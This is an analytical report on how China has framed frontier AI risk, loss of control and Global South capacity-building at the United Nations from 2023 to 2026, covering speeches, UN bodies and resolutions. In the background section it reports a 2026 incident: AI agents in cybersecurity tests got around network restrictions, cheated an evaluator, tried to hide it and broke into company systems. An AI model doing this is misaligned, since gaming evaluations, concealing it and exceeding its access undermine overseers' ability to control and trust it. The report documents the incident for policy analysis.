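# China, frontier AI risk and the Global South at the United Nations

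## Background: frontier AI risk, the UN's AI bodies and who speaks for China

Since 2023 the Chinese government has used the United Nations to set out how it thinks the world should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Its diplomats warn that AI could slip out of human control and ask that the rules come from the UN, where every country has a seat. They present both points as the cause of developing countries. The United States, the leading AI power, opposes this effort. In September 2025 a White House official told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by Laura Caroli and Matt Mande published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

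What does China want when it speaks about dangerous AI at the UN in the name of developing countries, and how can anyone tell? Caroli and Mande think the Chinese Communist Party sees UN governance as a chance to weaken American leadership in AI and win goodwill while Washington stays away. They may well be right, but a government can want influence and also fear an AI accident, so evidence of the first motive does not rule out the second.

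### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time and the systems built on them. The World Internet Conference is a Beijing organisation that grew out of the Chinese government's annual internet summit. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability alone, with no fixed threshold for model size or the computing power used in training. The definition also covers robots and AI agents that run on such models. Agents are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help.

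Frontier AI risk is the large-scale harm that the most capable AI systems could cause. The main causes include misuse and system failure. Misuse is when a person sets out to do damage and AI makes it easier, and cyberattacks are the clearest example. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. System failure can cause harm that nobody intended, such as when a system invents a fact or writes faulty code. Agents make this worse because they may act on the error before a person can step in.

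The third is loss of control (失控 in Chinese), in which AI systems act outside effective human direction. Between May and July 2026, for example, AI agents in cybersecurity training and tests at the American company OpenAI got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN's expert body on AI, found in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no human directed the individual steps.

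Whether that episode was a loss of control or a warning of one depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path back, and judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. The UN Panel's press notice, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines it more broadly, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did stop the agents in 2026. The Panel was little reassured by this, though it did not estimate how likely a severe case is.

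Chinese official texts often divide AI risks into inherent risks (内生), which arise in the AI system itself, and derived risks (衍生), which arise from its use. They also use the language of control for matters other than loss of control over AI, including political control, cybersecurity and reliance on domestic technology. A Chinese official who calls for "controllable" AI may therefore be concerned about runaway agents or about dependence on foreign chips.

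### The Global South and China's place in it

"Global South" is a loose diplomatic name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, with no official list of members. Some scholars prefer a near-synonym, "Global Majority". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses that term for countries in much the same regions that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation.

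The Group of 77, founded by 77 developing countries in 1964, is the nearest thing these countries have to a formal voice in UN negotiations. It now has 134 members, and its negotiator on AI was Tony Oweke, who later wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". The Group counts China as a member, while Beijing describes itself as a supporter standing alongside it. Countries other than China usually read out the joint statements, as Iraq did in September 2025 and Uruguay did the following February with the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). These statements reflect what more than a hundred governments could accept, and it would be a mistake to treat them as Chinese documents just because China's name is in the title.

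China calls itself the world's largest developing country, a claim that is defensible by income per head but much less so in AI. According to the Panel's first report, as summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. Okolo and Raji put China's share of AI patents at 69.7% and repeatedly treat it as an exception among the countries they discuss. So China is diplomatically part of the developing world, but in AI technology it belongs with the United States. Its interests may therefore differ from those of a country with no large data centre, even when both call for wider access to AI, because China would be selling the technology and the other country buying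 it.

### What the UN can decide

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on how states should behave, such as one urging them to make AI safe, are recommendations and create no legal duty. However, the Assembly can bind the UN itself. It sets the UN's budget, creates bodies such as expert panels, and appoints people to them.

The Security Council has 15 members and can take decisions that bind every UN member. Any of its five permanent members, including China and the United States, can veto such a decision. The Council has debated AI, and at its September 2025 debate China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, criticized "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS took as a reference to American export controls.

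Almost all global agreements between governments on AI are voluntary. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) calls international responses "overwhelmingly non-binding". Companies and campaigners now take part in many of the talks, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) argues that states still set the agenda, decide what agreements contain and control whether they are carried out.

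The present UN bodies grew out of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts whom Secretary-General António Guterres brought together in 2023. Diplomats from poorer countries could use a finding in its final report, published in September 2024, that the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while at least a hundred states belonged to none. Chesterman, who cites the count, was the Advisory Body's principal researcher. The experts recommended a scientific panel, modelled on those for climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue among governments.

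Governments took up both ideas that same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that the General Assembly annexed to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact is a political commitment and is not legally binding. Chesterman writes that there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious at the summit that produced it.

Negotiations over what the two bodies would do, led by Spain and Costa Rica, took most of another year. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). The resolution excludes military AI from the work of both bodies.

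The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, including two scientists from China, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. The Panel assesses existing research and publishes one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs as needed. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The UN does not review or approve the findings. The General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, after the United States requested a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Their term ends in February 2029.

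The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half. It meets once a year for up to two days and is open to every member state, as well as to companies, researchers and civil society. Participants discuss safety, human rights, open-source models and the gap between rich and poor countries. At the end, the two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. The first session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as a meeting of all 193 member states, but the United Nations' own page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gives delegations from 163 countries, which is the safer figure for attendance. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs.

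The Dialogue is not guaranteed to continue after its New York session. The co-chairs of that session are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. During that review, in the session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue will continue.

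The written submissions gathered in preparation for Geneva help explain why China's message has an audience. The organisers collected more than 1,500 over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building is the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, computing power, data and institutions. A state that offers this help is responding to what most governments asked for, whatever else it hopes to gain.

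### Who speaks for China

President Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang speak for the state as a whole, and other Chinese bodies follow their lead. Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi took up the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders later that year. Below them, the foreign ministry states China's position to other governments. Its missions to the UN in New York and Geneva negotiate texts, deliver statements and cast votes.

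Much of the power over AI companies lies outside the foreign ministry. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry and its technical standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes and enforces many of the rules for AI services. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planner, also takes part in AI diplomacy and published a plan for international cooperation at the World AI Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai each July. Because these bodies and the foreign ministry have different jobs and audiences, a foreign ministry warning in New York about loss of control is weak evidence of what the internet regulator will require of Chinese companies.

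It is harder to tell whether universities and research institutes speak for China. Chinese law puts a Communist Party committee in charge of each public university, and some institutes belong to ministries. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, for example, belongs to the industry ministry. At a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, the Academy launched an international initiative for pooling tests of AI models. Formally the project was the Academy's, but it seems very unlikely to have gone ahead against the ministry's wishes.

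The World Internet Conference's work on frontier AI is a more mixed case. Two of the three co-leads come from Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the third, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at Cambridge. The contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, the online arm of the Party newspaper *People's Daily* and SaferAI, a European safety group. According to a note, the text is not linked to the position of any country or institution. This is formally correct, and it would be wrong to quote the text as Chinese policy, though it would also be odd to treat it as the work of outsiders.

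Scholarly writing is sometimes very close to the official line. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for a system with the UN at its core and criticizes rules made by "small cliques". A year earlier, Ma had warned against "high fences around a small yard". The overlap might come from conviction, caution or instruction, and readers can't tell which from the wording alone. Scholarly writing is more informative when it departs from the official line or gives more weight to a danger than officials do.

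### China's main proposals, 2023 to 2026

- October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative
- July 2024: General Assembly resolution 78/311, on AI capacity-building
- July 2024: Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance
- September 2024: AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All
- December 2024: Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, with Zambia
- July 2025: Global AI Governance Action Plan
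- July 2025: proposal for WAICO
- July 2026: agreement to establish WAICO

Each of these kinds of act supports a different sort of conclusion. A speech is good evidence of what a government wants others to hear but poor evidence of what it believes, since a government can warn about AI without giving anything up. Votes reveal a little more, because a delegation has to accept or refuse a particular text, but when the Assembly adopts a resolution by consensus, no country's individual choice is recorded. A treaty binds the states that ratify it only to the duties in its articles, which can be slight. Delivered money and equipment prove that a promise was serious but not why it was made, because training courses and cheap computing power help the country that receives them and also win customers and votes for the giver. Scholarship shows which ideas are in circulation and what the authorities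 will let people publish, and occasionally, when an official later repeats an argument, where a policy came from. Domestic rules are the hardest test of whether China takes frontier AI risk seriously, because they impose costs on its own companies. Even so, a rule is weak evidence until somebody enforces it, and one with "safety" in its title may have been written mainly to control what people can read.

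## What Chinese officials have said about AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Chinese officials have told the United Nations since July 2023 that AI could escape human control. In most of those speeches, they have also accused other countries, usually unnamed, of blocking access to technology. An ambassador gave the warning first and the president gave it three years later, though it was weaker in between. The complaint about access also changed as China became a large supplier of AI.

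### 2023: a pause button and a complaint about barriers

The Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, began with familiar harms such as false information, lost privacy and disrupted employment, then singled out misuse by terrorists and extremists as a significant threat to international peace (*2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, 2023).

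Zhang compared AI to a wild horse that might run away, and asked governments to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". He also wanted to rule out "autonomous machine killing". According to the United Nations record, he said people must keep the ability to "press the pause button at critical moments"; his own mission's English text refers to a stop button. Zhang called for testing across the whole life of an AI system, and told leading technology companies not to develop or use risky technologies that might have serious negative consequences. At the same meeting the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi, who attended as an expert and not as a state representative like Zhang, went further and spoke of human extinction.

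According to the UN record, Zhang then accused "certain developed countries" of pursuing technological hegemony, forming exclusive clubs and obstructing the technological development of others. The mission's version has "a certain developed country", presumably the United States, which had restricted exports of advanced chips to China nine months earlier. The South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’* led with the accusation. Zhang proposed that the UN play a central coordinating role and that each country be free to regulate AI according to its own national conditions.

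Three months later China issued the Global AI Governance Initiative, an eleven-point text that it has since sent to a UN commission on science and technology (China, 2025). The fifth point covers human control and tests graded by risk, and it makes the organisations that research and develop AI responsible for maintaining that control. The Initiative does not mention a pause button, but it repeats the warning about terrorists and objects to exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures".

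Some of the dangers in the Initiative are political. China opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order", and asked suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to. China censors its own internet, so it has obvious reasons to want this, but many developing countries also have reasons to dislike foreign influence over what their citizens read. In the Initiative's last point, China supported UN discussions about a new international institution to govern AI, which would go further than anything the UN has since created.

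### 2024 and 2025: the warning fades

The Shanghai Declaration, issued at the World AI Conference in July 2024, treats AI safety mainly as a matter of data security, privacy, hacking and disinformation. It also mentions terrorists, but not AI systems escaping human control.

The Security Council returned to the subject on 19 December 2024, with the American secretary of state in the chair. Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, called AI a double-edged sword and asked that it be "genuinely safe, reliable, fair and under control", according to the United Nations record. Most of what he said about control concerned weapons. He recalled that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden had agreed in Lima the month before that humans must control nuclear weapons, and he urged the major powers to be prudent with military AI. He also named hacking and data fraud as civilian dangers. He asked for risk assessment, testing and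 better training of practitioners, and added that nobody should "allow fear to paralyse our progress".

South Korea's delegate described the larger danger more clearly at the same meeting, warning of threats from "AI being out of human control". Since the idea came up there, Fu's choice of emphasis was probably deliberate. Fu spoke at length about other countries' behaviour, attacking small cliques, rules that a few countries impose on the rest, and ideological barriers that keep developing countries from new technology. He wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, a phrase Chinese diplomats have used since.

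Inside China, the message at this time was mostly about growth. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi stressed self-reliance and practical applications to the Party's top decision-making group, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). He also said development should be safe, but listed this as one of several qualities.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. In the tenth of its 13 items, which covers safety, China proposed timely risk assessment, a testing system, sharing of threat information, emergency response, and research to make AI easier to explain. The item names misuse, abuse and data leaks as dangers. It does not mention systems that act outside human direction, although the plan's opening paragraph calls for "controllability". The plan gives far more practical detail on capacity-building than on control.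 Its twelfth item asks governments to give capacity-building a prominent place on the global agenda, and lists joint laboratories, infrastructure, training and shared datasets.

Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu made similar points at the Security Council on 24 September 2025. According to the United Nations transcript, he asked that AI remain under human control and that states prevent lethal weapons that operate without human intervention. He also returned to the concern about terrorists, along with extremists and criminal networks, and asked the Council to promote a joint response. But these points came third in his speech, after ethics and a long passage on access to technology in which he condemned export barriers, broken supply chains and overstretching the concept of national security. Ma promised 200 training programmes for developing countries and welcomed the UN's new Scientific Panel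 and Global Dialogue.

Michael Kratsios spoke next, for the United States. He rejected global governance of AI and listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. China's few mild sentences about human control made it sound more cautious than the United States that day.

### 2026: the warning returns from higher up

In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang told business leaders at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian that the world could not ignore "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses". He said the consequences could be serious if governance fell behind. The AFP report in The Standard applies the remark to frontier technology such as AI, although Li's own words refer to technology in general.

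The government's white paper on global governance, published the same month, was closer to earlier official statements. According to TRT World's *China calls for global AI body, greater Global South representation*, it calls for a UN framework on AI, benefits for developing countries, an end to any AI arms race and meaningful human control over weapons. It also promotes WAICO, China's planned treaty body.

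At the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July, Industry Minister Li Lecheng promised training for developing countries, and Ambassador Jia Guide spoke in the session on bridging AI divides. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026), Jia asked for capacity-building and for the UN to be the main channel. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. The summary mentions no particular danger from AI, which is unsurprising given the session's topic.

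Eleven days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) asked how people were to "get along with thinking machines". His four themes were, in order, innovation, security, culture and governance. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control, and said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

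In the same paragraph as the passage on human control, Xi asked his audience to oppose overstretching national security in AI and any attempt to put one country's security above that of others. He also warned of a "new historical injustice" if poor countries fell behind. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* reasonably treated the speech as partly a criticism of American curbs on sharing technology.

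The chair's statement from the same conference has more to offer a reader who wants to know what Chinese officials are worried about. The full text, in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), has 15 points, and four in a row deal with danger:

- AI must always remain under human control, with laws, monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep it there.
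- Frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. Leading companies worldwide should research with prudence, put guardrails on large language models and deploy frontier models safely.
- AI agents need clear limits on what they may decide and do, and people must be able to trace their behaviour.
- Governments should fight misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and set up global mechanisms for managing a crisis.

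The chair's statement is more specific about frontier models than any of the earlier documents. That may be partly because AI agents at OpenAI had been breaking out of their test environments in the same months. The statement is not binding, though, and other governments attended without having to sign it.

Fu Cong repeated parts of this message at the Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), which draws on a report by the state broadcaster, he asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for action against terrorists who misuse AI. He also asked for a guarantee that humans always make the final decision in military uses. He devoted about as much of the reported speech to exclusive "small circles" and countries that force others to choose a side.

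On 24 November Fu spoke again, in a Council debate about conflict and technological change. He warned that AI and unmanned systems could escalate conflicts, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He again objected to technological barriers and bloc confrontation, and to the use of a technological lead to violate other states' sovereignty.

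### What grew, what stayed and what is missing

The table shows how often each theme comes up. "Warning" means the speaker or text raised the possibility of AI escaping control. "Control" means the speaker or text called only for AI to stay controllable or under human control. A dash means a summary or press report does not mention the theme.

| Statement | Text | Loss of control | Human final decision on weapons | Misuse by terrorists | Technology barriers or blocs | Capacity-building | UN as main channel |
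|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Security Council, July 2023 | Full | Warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Access only | Yes |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Full | Control | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fu, Security Council, December 2024 | Full | Control | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Full | Control | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
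| Ma, Security Council, September 2025 | Full | Control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White paper, June 2026 | Report | – | Yes | – | – | Access only | Yes |
| Li Qiang, Dalian, June 2026 | Report | Warning | – | – | – | – | – |
| Jia, Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Summary | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xi, WAIC, July 2026 | Full | Warning | No | No | Yes | Yes | "Important role" |
| Chair's statement, WAIC, July 2026 | Full | Control | No | Yes | Indirect | Yes | Yes |
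| Fu, Security Council, September 2026 | Summary | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Fu, Security Council, November 2026 | Report | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |

The dashes are weak evidence that an official didn't mention a topic, because a summary can omit parts of a speech. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025) leaves out terrorists and autonomous weapons, but the UN transcript shows that Ma spoke about both. Fu may well have mentioned loss of control in September or November 2026.

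The objection to barriers is the most consistent theme and appears in every full text, although the chair's statement has only a mild version about fair competition and stable supply chains. Support for the UN is nearly as consistent. In July 2026, Xi used weaker wording than his diplomats usually do, asking countries to "recognize the important role of the United Nations" in a speech that also celebrated a new organisation in Shanghai. The chair's statement returned to the UN's "central role", so Xi's wording is little evidence of a change in policy.

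Zhang's language about loss of control in 2023 was as strong as anything Xi said three years later, and arguably stronger, because it included the means to stop a system. Over that period the speakers became more senior, and the chair's statement added technical detail. Seniority matters because ministries and companies will study a president's phrase for instructions, whereas an ambassador can suggest something that nobody in Beijing pursues.

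China's case against barriers also changed. In 2023 Zhang defended the right of developing countries to obtain technology, at a time when American chip controls restricted what China itself could buy. By 2026 Jia and Fu were defending the right of countries to choose their technology. That argument suits a seller whose customers face pressure to buy American, and by then Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). In September 2026 Fu turned the trade complaint into a claim about AI risk, adding that exclusive blocs would split technical standards, make systems incompatible and so endanger global security. The claim has some merit, because incompatible standards could make it harder to respond to an accident, but it is also convenient for China.

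Chinese officials' wording on weapons has varied more than their position. Zhang opposed killing by autonomous machines, Ma opposed lethal weapons that operate without human intervention, and Fu wanted humans always to keep the final decision. These statements would allow a weapon that finds its own targets, provided a person approves the strike. In a 2025 paper to the UN, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, China held humans ultimately responsible and asked states not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called military AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University (2026). China therefore wants to regulate these weapons but expects them to remain in use.

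In the full texts, no official defined loss of control, described a case of it or said how likely it is. None proposed a level of capability at which developers should stop, or a way for one country to check another's compliance. No official mentioned Zhang's pause button again. None named a Chinese company or model as a source of danger, or discussed the use of AI for surveillance.

### How "inherent and derived risks" reached the Security Council

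Neither the Initiative of 2023 nor the Action Plan of 2025 pairs "inherent" with "derived" risks. Xi used the pair in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, when he asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, the official English for 内生和衍生风险. Inherent risks come from the system itself, and secondary, or derived, risks come from its use. In his next sentence, he listed laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response as the remedies.

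The chair's statement repeats Xi's remedies almost word for word. It also applies the distinction between inherent and derived risks to AI agents, which it says need stronger "endogenous" security and protection against the risks "derived from their application". "Endogenous" is another translation of 内生. For example, an agent that ignores its limits is an inherent risk, while a criminal who gives a working agent a harmful task is a derived one.

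Fu used the same seven characters at the Security Council 68 days after Xi's speech. According to Yicai's summary, he linked them to regulation and emergency response, as Xi had, and added cross-border cooperation. He then turned immediately to risks from terrorists, extremists and criminals. These are all derived risks, and the summary contains no example of an inherent one.

Fu was quoting the president, which shows that he was stating a position set by China's top leadership and gives his words more authority than an ambassador's usually have. For the same reason, his words are not independent evidence that China's diplomats worry about the design of AI models.

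Two official accounts of Xi's speech leave out the phrase "loss of control". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), which summarises the speech a day after he gave it, says only that AI should be "secure and controllable". Xinhua's English report quotes his sentence about national security in full but also omits the phrase. Perhaps the point seemed too minor or too technical to include. Official publicity did not present loss of control as the main point of the speech, although many foreign readers took it that way.

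### What did Xi mean by "loss of control"?

Specialists disagreed about this within days. Stanford's DigiChina project, which studies Chinese technology policy, collected their views in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, thought the phrase was new and interesting. She did not know of Xi speaking before about losing control of AI in particular, though he had raised the danger for future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January. She thought 失控 ("loss of control") most probably meant AI systems that misbehave. But she doubted that Chinese leaders were worried about *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. She also noted that the meaning of "control" varies widely in Chinese policy.

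To Arcesati, the word "inherent" suggested that Xi might be concerned about flaws in the design of models. But she also cited an essay that the Party's main theory journal had published the day before the speech, in which human control seemed to include preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. That is a much broader concern than whether AI systems follow instructions. She wanted to see whether the speech would lead to more technical safety research or just to tighter control of the industry.

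Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, paid more attention to where Xi had placed safety in his speech. She wrote that leaders used to leave it to the end of a speech or mention it dutifully in a list, but Xi had now placed it prominently, and had done something similar at a science conference a few days earlier. Lu saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and attributed it to the progress of Chinese models. In her account, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant while Chinese models lagged, but once those models approached the frontier, China had to address other countries' fears if it wanted to lead and find buyers.

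Lu's argument is convincing for Xi but less so for the diplomats, because safety was already second of Zhang's five principles in 2023. Lu's explanation is also compatible with a good deal of calculation, and she left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. Even on this favourable reading, then, Chinese leaders talk more about safety partly because they want influence.

Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, focused more on consequences and expected stricter rules at home, with more tests before release and limits on what Chinese AI providers may publish. Xi had also reaffirmed his support for open-source AI, and she thought the worldwide popularity of Chinese models gave Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Her forecast of stricter rules could come true whoever is right about the phrase, because a government may tighten rules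 for fear of rogue AI or public disorder, or to stop know-how from leaking abroad.

Arcesati's doubt seems partly right. Xi's remedies are regulatory and do not include alignment research. But the chair's statement calls for limits on what agents may decide and for ways to trace what they do, which does not fit the broadest readings of "control". These measures address software that exceeds its authority, a problem close to the UN Scientific Panel's definition of loss of control but far from superintelligence. Chinese officials have most likely begun to worry about unreliable agents in banks and power grids. It is unclear from the speeches whether they also fear something worse.

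### Two attempts to read the whole record

*Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) tries to be more systematic than most commentary, which relies on a few memorable lines. The two researchers, at the University of Łódź in Poland, collected the Chinese texts of 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025, using the website of China's mission. They labelled passages by theme (development, society, economy, governance, AI, security, and "hegemony and the West") and counted how often passages labelled AI also had another label.

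AI accounted for 322 labelled passages, or 3.8% of the total, so it was a minor subject in China's UN diplomacy. It overlapped with development 165 times (40% of all 412 overlaps), with governance 121 times (29.4%) and with security 54 times (13.1%). One passage can carry several labels, so these percentages are not shares of the speeches about AI. The ranking still matches the statements of those two years, which discussed capacity-building in detail and danger in only a sentence or two.

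The count doesn't measure how often diplomats spoke about loss of control, because the study had no label for it and its "security" label also covered military matters, cybersecurity and data protection. The study found only seven overlaps between AI and hegemony, which seems low given the complaints Fu and Ma made at the Council. The coding may have missed attacks on "small cliques" that name no country. The paper gives the total for the hegemony label as 196 in one place and 232 in another, so its smaller numbers may also be unreliable. The sample ends before the warnings of 2026.

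Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude that China is deliberately vague, using words like "fairness" and "people-centred" that attract many governments without committing Beijing to anything in particular. That is plausible, but diplomats from most countries talk this way at the UN, and the study doesn't compare China with any of them. The researchers also find that Chinese speakers avoid discussing surveillance, the enforcement of rules and data moving across borders. The full texts support the finding on surveillance and enforcement, but the claim about data is too broad, because China's capacity-building plan of September 2024 calls for lawful and orderly data flows across borders.

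*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more hopeful. MIRI is an American group that believes superhuman AI could kill everyone and wants an international agreement to prevent it. The memo collects statements that, in MIRI's view, show that China wants to coordinate. One is important because it dates from a period when the warning was otherwise faint. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious and severe danger that people ignore, and he offered to discuss robust rules under the UN.

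The memo selects its quotations to make a case. It includes Zhang's remarks about a runaway horse and a stop button but leaves out his attack on a certain developed country. It quotes Xi on loss of control but not on national security. It also places Chinese scientists who speak of extinction beside officials who never have, which makes the government sound more alarmed than its own words justify. Even an unselective collection would show only what Beijing wants to be heard saying. The quotations are genuine, however, and foreign negotiators can use them. For example, they can cite Zhang's speech if Chinese diplomats ever oppose a proposal for a way to stop a dangerous system.

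## UN resolutions and votes: what China sponsored, supported and opposed

The General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265, and China led the second, resolution 78/311, three months later. Each country cosponsored the other's resolution. Since then, China has voted for the UN's Scientific Panel, which the United States opposed, and has been more cautious on resolutions about weapons.

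### The two resolutions of 2024

The American draft had 55 sponsors, not including China, when it reached the Assembly, according to the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). By the time the Assembly adopted the text on 21 March, it had 123 sponsors, including China, according to Lederer's Associated Press report *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (2024). The American delegate said her country had worked with more than 120 others on the wording, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

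China's text followed on 1 July, after four rounds of consultations, according to China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). It had more than 140 sponsors, and the South China Morning Post counted the United States among them. Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were early sponsors of both drafts. The early sponsors of China's draft also included Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela, according to the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. The United States co-sponsored the text alongside these three countries even though it had sanctions on them at the time.

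Both resolutions cover only civilian AI. The table compares their operative clauses, the numbered paragraphs in which the Assembly says what should happen. The clauses from China's resolution come from the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024).

| Subject | 78/265, led by the United States | 78/311, led by China |
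|---|---|---|
| Safety | Clause 6: test systems and reduce risks before release; let users and outsiders report flaws and incidents; promote human oversight of automated decisions; label AI content where feasible | No clause of its own. Clause 1 mentions "minimizing its risks"; clause 7 asks states to weigh benefits and risks when expanding tools such as open-source AI |
| Human rights | Clause 5: protect rights throughout a system's life; stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Clauses 2 and 3: respect human rights; no call to stop using any system |
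| Technology access | Clause 4: connectivity, data, computing resources, and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | Clauses 4 and 5: infrastructure, training, joint laboratories, and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" |
| Trade conditions | Clause 9: collaborate on a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" | Clause 6: the same phrase, as a direct call on the international community |
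| Finance | Clause 4: mobilise financing for developing countries and aim for more research funding | Clause 2: increase financing and technical assistance |
| Role of the UN | Clause 13: the UN "uniquely contributes" to global consensus on safe AI | Clause 12: a "central and coordinating role in international development cooperation" |
| Follow-up | Continued discussion | Clause 15: a report by the Secretary-General on developing countries' difficulties, "within existing resources" |

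The American resolution is much more detailed on safety of the two. Its sixth clause has 17 parts, several of which describe steps a developer could take, such as testing a model before release or accepting reports of flaws from outsiders. The resolution doesn't mention AI escaping human control. The closest passage is a line in the preamble about accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors", although the American delegate who introduced the resolution spoke of existential challenges.

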